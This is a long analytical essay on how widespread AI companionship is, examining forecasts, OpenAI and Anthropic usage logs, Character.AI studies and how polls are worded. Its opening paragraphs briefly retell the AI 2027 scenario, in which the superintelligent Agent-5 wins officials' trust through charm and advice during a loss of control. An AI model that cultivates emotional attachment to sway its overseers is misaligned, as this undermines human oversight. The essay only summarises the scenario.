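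In the ending where the race continues, senior officials also become attached to an AI. They gain access to Agent-5, a superintelligent model that is more engaging to talk to than any human, and almost all of them spend hours a day with it. Losing it would feel like working without a laptop "plus being abandoned by your best friend". In 2028, even people who distrust Agent-5 often mellow after long conversations with it because it is so lovable and wise.

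By its authors' account, the plot of *AI 2027* does not depend on companionship, and the outcome would be the same if officials felt nothing for Agent-5. The authors explain in a separate note that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the charisma and political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. *AI 2027* attributes Agent-5's success mainly to good advice, speed, and a case for trusting it that many important people already believed.

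It seems fair for the main plot of a story about losing control of AI to follow the few hundred people who might prevent it, rather than teenagers using chatbots at home. That focus is less convincing where the plot depends on public opinion, since voters who love their chatbots may want different laws from voters who only fear for their jobs. The scenario may give companion use too little weight, but showing this would take evidence about how attachment to chatbots affects people's political views, which a scenario can't supply.

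### The romantic companion question

In May 2021, before Kokotajlo wrote his first scenario, MaxR (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how many customers the most popular romantic AI companion would have before 2025. By the time the question closed in July 2023, 83 forecasters had submitted predictions, which the site combined into an estimate of 5.84 million customers. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" in February 2025, so there is no official result to check the estimate against.

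The answer depends heavily on who counts as a customer. Replika's 40 million sign-ups in 2025 would be nearly seven times the estimate, though counting only people who pay would give a much smaller figure. Zhou and colleagues had reported 660 million XiaoIce users in 2018, more than a hundred times the estimate, so anyone who accepted XiaoIce as a romantic companion and its users as customers could have answered the question three years before MaxR asked it. Most forecasters presumably had a narrower definition in mind.

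The 83 forecasters had considered romance with AI and expected one product to attract millions of people, so it would be unfair to mark them as wrong on this evidence.

Metaculus also has a question on when most Americans will personally know someone who has dated an AI. The median answer from 92 forecasters is October 2032, with a range from February 2029 to May 2038. This sounds like a forecast of mass romance with machines, but it needn't be. Suppose each person knows 100 people well enough to hear about their love lives, and a share *p* of the population has dated an AI and admits it. If such people are spread evenly, the chance of knowing at least one is

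1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

This passes 50% when *p* is about 0.7%. In practice, people who have dated an AI would cluster among the young and many would not tell anyone, so the true threshold is probably higher. But the forecast could come true even if 98% of people had never dated an AI.

### The panel's forecast of daily companionship

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members predicted what users would demand to give up their chatbots, had earlier made the most careful forecast of companion use. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Participants forecast the proportion of U.S. adults who would report using AI for companionship "at least once daily" at the start of 2028, 2031 and 2041.

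As a starting point, panel members saw a July 2025 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. In that poll, 6% of US adults said they used AI for companionship at least once a day and 16% said they had ever done so. The experts expected steady growth:

| End of year | Median expert | Middle half of experts | A typical expert's own range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8% to 15% | 7% to 15% |
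| 2030 | 15% | 11% to 25% | 10% to 25% |
| 2040 | 30% | 16% to 40% | 15% to 45% |

The third column gives the spread of the experts' central estimates. The last column shows how unsure a typical expert was, as a range the expert thought had a 50% chance of containing the true figure. A tenth of the experts thought the 2040 figure would be above 60%, while the public expected only 20%.

The experts had considered companionship, but they expected it to grow more slowly than use at work. The median expert expected the share of adults who use AI for companionship daily to grow about two and a half times by 2030, and the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI to grow more than fourfold, from 4.1% to 18%. The comparison is rough because one figure is a share of adults and the other is a share of hours.

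Much of the panel's disagreement was about what AI companionship resembles. One member expected it to level off at about a quarter of US adults, the share who go to therapy. Another compared it with Facebook, which about half of adults used daily in 2021. Members who gave high forecasts cited loneliness, better AI, and teenagers who would carry the habit into adulthood. Those who gave low forecasts expected the novelty to wear off, most people to find a machine's company unfulfilling, or suicides linked to chatbots to lead to regulation.

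One forecaster, who had Grok in the car, Alexa in the kitchen and Meta's AI in a pair of glasses, wrote, "I do not use them for companionship, but I do miss them". A pollster asking whether people use AI for companionship would have to record this forecaster's answer as no.

### What will count as companionship

The forecast has a flaw that may matter more than any of these arguments. The headline question was about companionship, but to settle it the organisers will look for a national poll on daily use of AI for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships", which is a much wider category. AP-NORC asked only about companionship and left respondents to decide what the word meant.

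A man who asks ChatGPT every night how to cope with his divorce may not think of this as companionship. If so, he would answer no to AP-NORC's question, but probably yes to a pollster who mentioned emotional support. Suppose 6% of adults use AI daily for what they call companionship and another 5% use it daily only for emotional support. A poll with the wider wording would find 11%, slightly above the experts' median for 2027, even if nobody had changed their habits since 2025.

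Murphy and colleagues use both versions. Their abstract gives the forecast that AI will "provide daily companionship for 15% of adults" by 2030. Their summary gives the same 15% with the longer list of uses, and compares it with the 6% from the narrow question.

If several suitable polls exist, the organisers will use the most recent reliable one. If there are none from the previous twelve months, they will survey at least 1,000 adults themselves and ask specifically about companionship, which would bring back the narrow wording. The result may therefore depend on which pollster runs a survey in 2027. If the true figure is 10%, a survey of 1,000 also has a margin of error of about 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 1.9 percentage points, so chance alone could produce a result anywhere from about 8% to 12%.

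Differences in wording already make figures hard to compare. Shimabukuro (2026) warns that *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), which found that 27% of adults have AI companions, asked "a different and much wider question" than other polls. The same caution applies to the 10% in *AI 2027*. It matches the panel's median for the end of the same year, but someone can use a chatbot for company every day without considering it a close friend, or consider it a close friend and talk to it once a week.

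The panel also deserves less credit for foresight than Kokotajlo does, since its organisers introduced the question by citing recent news stories about people who used chatbots for company. They asked how many people would use AI this way, but not how it would affect them. Their closest question was about obstacles to AI adoption, and one proposed obstacle was a backlash against environmental damage, intellectual decline and the mental health effects of replacing human company. The median expert expected no more than a quarter of the panel to say in 2030 that such a backlash had significantly slowed adoption.

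Commercial forecasts can be even vaguer. *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026*, by the market research company Forrester, predicted that 20% of Generation Z and Generation Alpha would "succumb to AI companions" in 2026. At the time, only 12% of online adults in the US and UK saw generative AI tools as a friend or companion. Generation Alpha includes children too young to type, so the 20% must refer to a narrower group. Nobody can say whether the forecast was too high without knowing both which group it covers and how often someone has to talk to a chatbot to count as having succumbed.

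### The forecasts compared

"Open" in the last column means that the date has not arrived or that no agreed measurement exists.

| Forecast | Date | What it said | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | People pay for chatbots in 2022 because they are fun | None, though this was already happening |
| Same | August 2021 | The user base for fun chatbots is mostly captured by 2024 | Mis-sizing (too low) |
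| Same | August 2021 | Hundreds of millions talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Mis-sizing (slightly too low) |
| Same | August 2021 | An AI friend plays video games with you in 2026 | Mis-sizing (too high or too early) |
| Same | August 2021 | Propaganda transforms public opinion, while AI friends have little influence | Mis-sizing of propaganda; possible mis-weighting of friendship |
| MaxR's Metaculus question | May 2021 | The largest romantic AI companion has 5.84 million customers before 2025 | Open |
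| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend in July 2027 | Size open; possible mis-weighting |
| Murphy and colleagues | November 2025 | 10%, 15% and 30% of US adults use AI daily for companionship by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040 | Open |
| Forrester | For 2026 | 20% of Generations Z and Alpha take up AI companions | Open |

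## Records of what people ask chatbots

Pollsters will settle most forecasts of companion use by asking people about themselves, but the companies that run chatbots can look at the messages. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published counts of what people ask for, and companionship makes up a few per cent at most in each. Researchers at Stanford found it in nearly everybody's chats on Character.AI. The gap is partly because people use different products for different things, but much of it comes from what each team chose to count.

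### How a usage study works

Researchers begin with a random sample, because ChatGPT alone receives billions of messages a day. Software removes names and other identifying details. A language model reads each message or conversation and picks a label, such as translation or computer programming, from a fixed list, so nobody at the company has to read private chats. People also label a smaller set by hand, and the researchers measure how often the model's labels match theirs. This smaller set has to come from users who agreed to share their chats, or from a public collection such as WildChat.

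An estimate of a rare use can be poor even when agreement is high. If 190 of 10,000 messages (1.9%) are about relationships, a model that catches 90% of them finds 171. If it also wrongly gives the label to 1% of the other 9,810, that adds 98, and the study reports 269 messages, or 2.7%. That total is about two-fifths too high, even though the model labelled almost 99% of the messages correctly.

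### What people ask ChatGPT

The largest of these studies is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. It covers use of the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. The sample contained 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's website.

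Over the year to mid-2025, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total to more than 70%. Work messages grew 3.4-fold, while other messages grew eightfold. Most of the growth in personal use came from people who already had accounts, so it wasn't mainly due to new users who were less likely to use the chatbot for work.

Hardly any of this personal use was openly about companionship or entertainment. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play 0.4%. The largest categories were practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%).

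These figures don't fully support either side of the argument about forecasters. Anyone who pictured chatbots mainly as tools for paid work left out most of what people send to ChatGPT, but most of this was homework, recipes and health questions, and very little was romance. Kokotajlo's 2021 guess that people would mostly want practical help and have a few open-ended conversations for fun fits the counts rather well.

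OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular series called Signals. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported that the balance between work and other use continued "in line with past trends". *From asking to doing* (2026), also from OpenAI, reported that by August more than a billion people were using ChatGPT and that multimedia was the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages. The multimedia share rose after the company released a new image generator in April, and it passed 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

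Some of that is surely people making pictures for amusement, but the multimedia category also includes other uses. OpenAI has published the full instructions it gives the labelling model, and the examples for multimedia include requests for an image of an astronaut riding a unicorn, a description of a photograph for a blind user, and slides for a tax law conference.

The series has no newer figure comparable to the 1.9%. Its public data files merge relationships, small talk and role-play into one topic called self-expression. *Signals individual data* (2026), which OpenAI updated in October, runs to September 2026 and also reports high-level topics. The data leave out business accounts, users who give their age as under 18 and, according to OpenAI's guide to the series (2026), anyone who has opted out of having their chats used for training. Teenagers are among the groups most often discussed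 in connection with AI companions, and people who confide in a chatbot have more reason than most to opt out.

### One label per message

OpenAI's labelling model may look at earlier messages for context, but it has to choose a single label for the user's last message. The examples in its instructions show where companionship can end up:

| Example message | Label | Published topic |
|---|---|---|
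| "Im feeling worried." | Relationships and personal reflection | Self-expression |
| "I want you to be my AI girlfriend." | Games and role-play | Self-expression |
| "I had an awesome day today; how was yours?" | Greetings and chitchat | Self-expression |
| "Give me tips for reducing stress." | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | Practical guidance |
| "Compose an apology email to my boss." | Personal writing or communication | Writing |

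A lonely man could send all five messages in one evening and think of them as a single talk with a friend. The 1.9% would include only the first. Two of the five would count as practical guidance and writing, the same categories as requests about flat tyres and birthday cards.

If just one in ten practical guidance messages came from someone who really wanted company or comfort, the 1.9% figure would rise by 2.8 percentage points to 4.7%. Nobody has measured that fraction, so one in ten is only an illustration. The published figure could also be too high, because the relationships label covers users who want ideas for a tenth wedding anniversary and may have no interest in ChatGPT's company.

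Entertainment is scattered even more widely across the categories. A poem about the sunset counts as writing, whether the user wants it for a class or for fun, and a picture of a unicorn counts as multimedia. The 0.4% for games and role-play therefore covers only part of what people do with ChatGPT for entertainment.

Chatterji and colleagues also sorted the same kind of data by what the user was trying to do. In OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages are "asking", 40% are "doing" and 11% are "expressing", where the user wants neither information nor a task done. OpenAI says expressing is mostly personal reflection, exploration and play. Its share is nearly five times the 2.3% for relationships and role-play combined, but it shouldn't be treated as a measure of companionship, because a message like "thanks, that worked" fits the definition as well as a confession does.

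### Emotional conversations with Claude

Anthropic looked for companionship directly in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). It searched about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025 for "affective" ones, in which someone talks to Claude because of an emotional or psychological need. This category includes coaching, counselling, advice about other people, companionship, and romantic or sexual role-play. It made up 2.9% of all conversations (131,484). Companionship and role-play together made up under 0.5%, and romantic or sexual role-play under 0.1%.

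The last figure partly reflects Anthropic's restrictions. The company trains Claude to discourage sexual role-play and prohibits sexually explicit content, so people who want an AI girlfriend probably use other chatbots.

Anthropic let its labelling model choose several labels for each conversation, because human raters had found that users mix many kinds of talk. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports that most conversations labelled as companionship were also labelled as relationship advice. If the model had been limited to one label, as OpenAI's is, an unknown but possibly large share of the companionship conversations would have been counted only as advice. Anthropic also noticed that long counselling or coaching conversations sometimes turned into companionship, although the user had not come for that.

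Three people checked the model's labels by hand on 100 conversations. They agreed with the model 84.3% of the time on the type of emotional conversation, and more often on other questions. To find emotional conversations that its categories had missed, Anthropic also had the model judge separately whether each conversation was emotionally important to the user. Of the conversations judged important, 86% fell into at least one of the categories. Many of the rest were about medical information, dreams or poems, which Anthropic had deliberately left out.

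Before counting, though, Anthropic removed every conversation mainly meant to create content, including stories, and every role-play in which the user sent fewer than four messages. That is reasonable in a study of emotional needs, but it means the 2.9% figure excludes some uses of AI for entertainment, such as having Claude write a ghost story every night.

The study also can't identify habitual users. Anthropic didn't analyze individual users, and its sample had at most 1.15 conversations per user in any of the emotional categories, which it took as a sign that a few heavy users weren't driving the result. But a random sample of a small fraction of conversations would look much the same even if they were, since someone who talks to Claude about his loneliness every night might appear in it only once.

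### A ranking that put companionship first

A 2025 Harvard Business Review article ranked "therapy and companionship" as the top use of generative AI. This ranking seems to contradict the figures of 1.9% of ChatGPT messages and 2.9% of Claude conversations.

The ranking came from posts on online forums such as Reddit and Quora. People post about what they find remarkable, and few would post about asking a chatbot how to cook salmon. In a hypothetical group of one million users, 500,000 ask a chatbot for recipes and 20,000 use one for company. If one in 5,000 of the recipe users and one in 100 of the companionship users post about it, there will be 100 posts about recipes and 200 about companionship. Companionship would then appear twice as common as cooking, when it is actually one twenty-fifth as common.

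Forum posts also cover every chatbot, including companion apps whose users don't appear in either company's logs. The ranking combined therapy and companionship into one category, which made it larger than either would be alone.

The logs are clearly better for measuring how common a use is. The forums may still help show how much a use affects people, because people tend to write about what has affected them. If companion use accounts for few messages but many testimonials, that may be because it affects people more than other uses do, or merely because it is more interesting to read about.

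### Character.AI users who donated their chats

People go to Character.AI to talk to characters, so companionship should be easier to find there. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared what users said about their use with what was in their chats. They recruited 1,131 US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Of these users, 237 also provided chat histories for an extra $20. The histories contained 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

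The researchers looked for companionship in three ways. First, they asked people for their primary use, and only 11.8% chose the social option. The other options included entertainment, defined as "for fun or to pass the time". Second, they asked people to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few words, and 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Third, they used language models to summarise and label the donated chats, and 92.9% of the people who donated chats had at least one conversation that counted as companionship.

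The survey question probably explains part of the spread. The social option was to see chatbots as "a personal, human-like means of interaction with social value", according to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Someone who just likes chatting to a fictional character might not choose that description. The question also allowed only one answer, although users' reasons overlap. Among the donors who chose entertainment, about 80% had chats that involved emotional support and about 79% had chats that explored romance.

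The 92.9% is the share of people who *ever* had a companionship conversation, and the average donor gave about 20 sessions. Even if each session had only a one-in-eight chance of involving companionship, 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93%, of donors would have at least one such session. On this platform, however, emotional and social support appeared in 80.3% of sessions and romantic role-play in 68.0%.

Zhang and colleagues report that 47.8% of people who did not name companionship as their main use had at least one companionship conversation, which doesn't fit the overall figure of 92.9%. If about 12% of donors named companionship, and all of them had such a conversation, the total would be only 12% + (88% × 47.8%), or 54%. Either the two percentages have different bases or one is wrong. The figures for entertainment users suggest that the higher one is closer to the truth.

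A harder problem is that much of this companionship is fiction, so the same conversation on Character.AI is often both companionship and entertainment. In one of the sample chats listed under emotional support, a user seeks a wise being's help to "carry on their legacy" and cope with a role in "an ongoing conflict", which sounds like the plot of a fantasy novel. The user may have been lonely and expressing it through the hero, or may have been enjoying a story, and the label doesn't show which. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in role-play, companionship can be part of the narrative rather than an ongoing relationship.

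### Well-being among Character.AI users

Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six questions on life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being. But among people with equally intensive use, those who named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots scored lower, with a coefficient of −0.48 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.70 to −0.25. The result held when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions (−0.32) or from their chats (−0.27).

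The gap was wider for people who used the chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves, but only when companionship use was measured by people's answers to the survey question. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main use, and there was no sign that chatbot companionship made up for having fewer close relationships.

All of this comes from a single survey, so it can't show whether unhappy people seek out AI companions or AI companions make people unhappy. Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey doesn't support that claim, because it did not track anybody's loneliness over time.

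The sample also has limits. Donors chose which chats to share and had to install a browser extension to do it. They had lower well-being than other participants and were more willing to confide in chatbots. The supplement's text describes them as more intensive chatbot users than other participants, but its regression table shows them as less intensive users. The sample also excludes people who tried the site and left, since everyone in it had used the site for over a month.

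For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), the same team, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. By then 108 had stopped using Character.AI. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number whose descriptions mentioned companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were also more likely to use them for company later. Companion use can therefore grow among existing users, which a forecast based on sign-ups would miss.

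Use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later, but there was a weak indirect link. Early users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being. For intensity of use, the path through continued use had a standardised size of −0.03, so someone one standard deviation above average at the start would be expected to score about three-hundredths of a standard deviation lower on well-being a year later by this route. The researchers measured later use, time with others and later well-being in the same survey, so the order in which these changed is uncertain.

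### Messages, users, tokens and hours

Even small shares of ChatGPT use can amount to millions of messages a day. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025) reports that users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025. At that volume, the 1.9% concerning relationships and personal reflection comes to about 47 million messages a day, and the 0.4% concerning games and role-play adds another 10 million.

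It is unclear how many people that represents. With 700 million weekly users, 2.5 billion messages a day is 25 messages per user per week, and about 330 million messages a week are about relationships and personal reflection. If each came from a different person, nearly half of all users would have sent one. If they all came from people who sent the average 25 messages, all on this subject, that would be 13 million people, or 1.9% of users. If the senders each sent 250 a week, it would be 1.3 million people, or 0.2%. The log figure is therefore compatible with the AP-NORC poll in which 6% of US adults reported daily companionship, but doesn't confirm it.

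OpenAI could probably narrow this range. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) tracked how many of 53 kinds of task each user in a sample had ever tried, and found that the number doubled within six months of signing up. The same records should show what share of users had tried companionship or role-play, and how often they did so again.

A company that charges by the token and reports its traffic in tokens will find much more role-play than one that counts messages, because a chatbot normally processes the whole conversation again before each reply. A conversation of many exchanges therefore uses far more tokens than the same number of separate questions. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, 50 separate questions use 50 × 200 = 10,000, while a single conversation of 50 exchanges uses 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 255,000, about 25 times as many. Fifty exchanges is a realistic length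 for role-play, since the donated Character.AI sessions averaged about 100 messages, presumably counting both sides.

An invented chatbot service shows how far apart the answers can be. It has 100 users. In a given week, 95 of them each ask 20 separate practical questions, which take half a minute apiece. The other five each have two companion conversations of 50 exchanges, at two minutes per exchange. With 200 tokens per exchange, companion use comes to:

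| Unit counted | Practical use | Companion use | Companion share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,900 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Users | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Users' messages | 1,900 | 500 | 21% |
| Minutes | 950 | 1,000 | 51% |
| Tokens | 380,000 | 2,550,000 | 87% |

All five percentages are for the same week. Anthropic counts conversations and OpenAI counts messages, and in this example counting conversations gives the lowest share. Anthropic wrote that its 2.9% agreed with earlier findings about ChatGPT, but similar percentages don't show similar behaviour when the units differ.

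The formula for companion use's share of AI's total influence compares hours, so *s* would be 51% for the invented service. Someone who took *s* from the conversation logs would use 0.5%.

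## What people say in surveys

Surveys can find people who use AI for company whether they confide in ChatGPT or have a Replika partner. But the answers depend on how people interpret the questions. Recent American polls put the share of adults who use AI for company between 4% and 27%, and most of that gap comes from differences in wording.

### Companionship in two national polls

The 6% that the forecasting panel took as its starting point comes from AP-NORC (2025). In July 2025 the poll asked 1,437 US adults, "About how often do you use artificial intelligence (AI) for each of the following?" One of the eight uses listed was "companionship", which was not explained. Two per cent answered almost constantly, 1% several times a day and 3% about once a day, for a total of 6% daily. Another 10% used AI for companionship less often, so 16% had used it that way at all. Among adults under 30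 the share was about a quarter, according to FOX 29's *Here's how Americans say they're using AI, according to poll*.

Seven months later, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 4% ever use chatbots for companionship (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). AP-NORC had found 6% doing so every day, although chatbots were less popular then. Chance doesn't explain the difference. The margins of error are about 1.7 percentage points for AP-NORC and 0.6 for Pew, so the ranges barely overlap, and both surveys could be right only if nearly everyone who ever uses AI for company does so daily.

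Pew and AP-NORC probably got different results because they asked in different ways. Pew first asked whether people ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and put the companionship question only to the 49% who said yes. A Replika user who doesn't think of Replika as that kind of chatbot would have said no and not been asked about companionship. AP-NORC asked everyone, and asked about AI in general. It also offered five answers that meant some use and only one that meant never, which may suggest to people that some use is normal.

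Pew also listed "emotional support or advice" separately, and 10% of adults said they used chatbots for that. AP-NORC had no such item, so people who turned to chatbots for emotional support could only report it as companionship.

Some of AP-NORC's 6% may also have answered carelessly. The share who said they use AI almost constantly was 2% each for companionship, shopping, and creating or editing images. Few people can be editing images almost constantly, so some respondents may have chosen the first answer for every item.

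### The survey that counted amusement

The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University got its 27% in May 2026 from a much wider definition. It gave AI users a list of seven purposes and classed anyone who had used AI for at least one of them in the past six months as an "AI companion user". The list included romantic chat and company when lonely, but the first purpose was "to amuse or entertain themselves", so asking a chatbot for one funny poem in that period was enough to qualify.

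When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked people in this group to describe their relationship with AI, 45% chose "just a tool", like a search engine or a calculator. One wrote, "I don't have a relationship with AI and I don't want one." Yet the center's news release (2026) describes the whole 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI.

The center also published how many of the group had used AI for each purpose, which allows a fairer comparison with Pew's results. Multiplying each share by 27% gives the share of all internet-using adults:

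| Purpose in the Elon survey | Share of the group | Share of internet-using adults | Nearest Pew figure (all adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% | 25% (fun or entertainment) |
| Personal advice | 38% | 10% | 10% (emotional support or advice) |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% | 10% (same item) |
| Loneliness | 20% | 5% | 4% (companionship) |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% | Not asked |

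The two surveys therefore give very similar figures for company and emotional support, even though their headline figures differ almost sevenfold. They also used different sampling methods. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling, while the Elon survey used an online panel from the polling firm YouGov and weighted it to resemble the population.

### Teenagers and other countries

In a separate Pew survey of teenagers, 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, according to *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026). *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 20% of adults aged 18 to 29 sought emotional support from chatbots, a larger share than among teenagers. Only 7% of these young adults said they used chatbots for companionship, close to the 6% of people aged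 30 to 49. Pew didn't ask adults about casual conversation, so if adults resemble teenagers, the survey missed many people who chat with AI but wouldn't call it support or companionship.

Worldwide figures are far higher. In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project, which consults the public about AI, surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In its report, *How the World Lives with AI*, 67% said they used AI for emotional support at least monthly, and 15% said they did so daily. AI is more popular in many of these countries than in the United States, but the sample also seems to lean towards heavy users, since 75% of the employees in it said they were expected to use AI at least weekly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cautions, in discussing another global survey, that online surveys in emerging economies can over-represent young, urban and educated people.

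George Mason University surveyed 507 American adults in December 2025, and 53.6% said they used chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, according to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*. Two months later, only 49% of adults told Pew that they used chatbots for any purpose. Either the 53.6% is a share of chatbot users, or the sample included unusually many of them.

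| Survey | Date | People asked | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | July 2025 | 1,437 US adults | How often they use AI for "companionship" | 6% daily, 16% ever |
| CIP | 2025 | Over 6,000 people in 70 countries | Using AI for emotional support | 15% daily, 67% monthly |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Whether they ever use chatbots "for companionship" | 4% |
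| Same | February 2026 | Same | Whether they ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% |
| Silberling, on Pew's teen survey | Published February 2026 | US teenagers | Emotional support or advice; casual conversation | 12%; 16% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | May 2026 | 4,031 internet-using US adults | Any of seven purposes, including amusement, in six months | 27% |

### Stigma and mistaken answers

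People may hide a habit that others look down on. In June 2026, 39% of US adults told Pew that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the reverse (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026). Young adults, who use chatbots most, are largely pessimistic too (Pew Research Center, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, 2026). People who share this view, or expect a pollster to share it, have a reason to deny using chatbots for companionship. But most respondents in the AP-NORC and Pew surveys answered online, which should make the habit easier to admit than it would be over the telephone.

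Using a chatbot doesn't seem to be embarrassing in itself. Only 14% of people who don't use one told Gottfried and colleagues that fear of being judged was even a minor reason why. But that question was about chatbots in general, and people may feel differently about admitting to an AI girlfriend.

Mistaken yes answers push the figures up, and they matter more when a habit is rare. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 adults use AI for company every day and half of them deny it. Suppose also that 2% of the other 960 say yes by accident, or because they count a voice assistant as company. The pollster then records 20 true yeses and about 19 false ones, and reports 3.9%. That is close to the true figure of 4%, but nearly half of the people counted as companion users aren't, so any findings about the group's age or loneliness will be unreliable.

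### Checking *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend in July 2027. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked the people it classed as companion users, "Do you consider AI to be a friend?" Of these, 31% said yes, and another 15% chose "It's more complicated than that". Companion users were 27% of internet-using adults, so about 8% of internet-using adults said yes, or about 12% if the second group is included. The Center didn't ask anyone else, but a person who doesn't use AI even for amusement is unlikely to call it a friend.

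This matches the forecast less closely than it seems to, because "friend" is a weaker word than "close friend". Most people would call a pleasant colleague a friend without expecting to confide in him or miss him badly if he moved away. Answers in the survey also varied with the wording. Only 17% said that AI had become "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when they had to choose between descriptions, but 42% of the same people agreed that their interactions with AI were "a kind of friendship" when they had only to agree or disagree. These are about 5% and 11% of internet-using adults.

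No question in the survey used the words "close friend", but two were about something similar. Among people who talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot if they no longer could, and 11% would rather have a conversation with AI than with friends or family. Those groups are 6.5% and 3% of internet-using adults. The share who considered AI a close friend in May 2026 was plausibly between 3% and 6.5%.

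The forecast's date was still fourteen months away. ChatGPT's reach among US adults rose from 34% to 44% in about a year, although Pew changed its question slightly. If close friendship with AI grew at the same pace, the range of 3% to 6.5% would become about 4% to 9% by July 2027. *AI 2027* probably set its figure somewhat too high, but it was not far off for a scenario that gave the subject a few lines. It also seems to have been right that these people would be mostly young, since 39% of companion users aged 18 to 44 called AI a friend, compared with 17% of older users.

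### Checking the panel's 6% and 10%

The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected 10% of US adults to use AI companions daily by the end of 2027, up from 6% in AP-NORC's poll. None of the newer polls described here repeats AP-NORC's question, so they can't show a trend, but they can put an upper limit on the figure for 2026.

In the Elon survey, 27% of internet-using adults were companion users, and only 36% of those used chatbots daily for any purpose. So at most just under 10% of internet-using adults (0.27 × 0.36) used them daily for company or amusement, which would barely reach the panel's forecast for 2027. The real figure was lower, because many of these daily users must have been using the chatbot for work or research on most days.

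Pew's results suggest that between 10% and 14% of adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or companionship, depending on how much the two groups overlap. In AP-NORC's poll, 6 of every 16 people who used AI for companionship did so daily. If the same ratio applies to Pew's results, roughly 4% to 5% of adults were daily users in February 2026, even with emotional support included. The 6% baseline therefore looks a little high, and reaching 10% by the end of 2027 would require the daily share to double in under two years.

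The panel could still be right if the poll that settles the question resembles AP-NORC's, since that format seems to get more people to say yes. A narrower reading of the question would make the forecast look much worse. In Stanford HAI's restatement, 10% of adults will "use an AI companion daily", and AI companionship means relationships with systems designed for ongoing emotional and social support. That sounds like companion apps, and only 3% of adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they ever use Character.AI.

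In AP-NORC's poll, 11% of adults used AI daily for work tasks, about twice the share who used it daily for companionship. The gap is wider when measured in messages: in ChatGPT's records, those about work outnumber those about relationships and personal reflection by roughly fifteen to one. Forecasters who concentrated on work chose the more common daily use, but the difference in the number of people is too small to justify ignoring companionship.

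### Firmer beliefs

In CIP's survey, 44.5% said they felt more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, and 4.8% said they felt less certain. CIP concludes that AI reinforces beliefs more powerfully than social media does.

People's own accounts can't establish whether using AI made them more certain. Suppose a tenant suspects that his landlord has overcharged him. He reads his lease, talks to a friend and asks ChatGPT, and by evening he is sure. He could truthfully tell a pollster that he felt more certain after using AI, but the lease alone might have convinced him. He may also misremember how unsure he was that morning. To isolate the chatbot's effect, a researcher would have to record people's certainty beforehand and randomly assign who can consult it.

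The comparison with social media is also weak because people use chatbots and social media differently. Someone who asks a chatbot how vaccines work wants an answer, and a good answer ought to leave him more certain. On social media he is more likely to meet strangers who disagree with him. Nor is greater certainty in itself a sign of manipulation or value drift, since the tenant may have been right about his rent.

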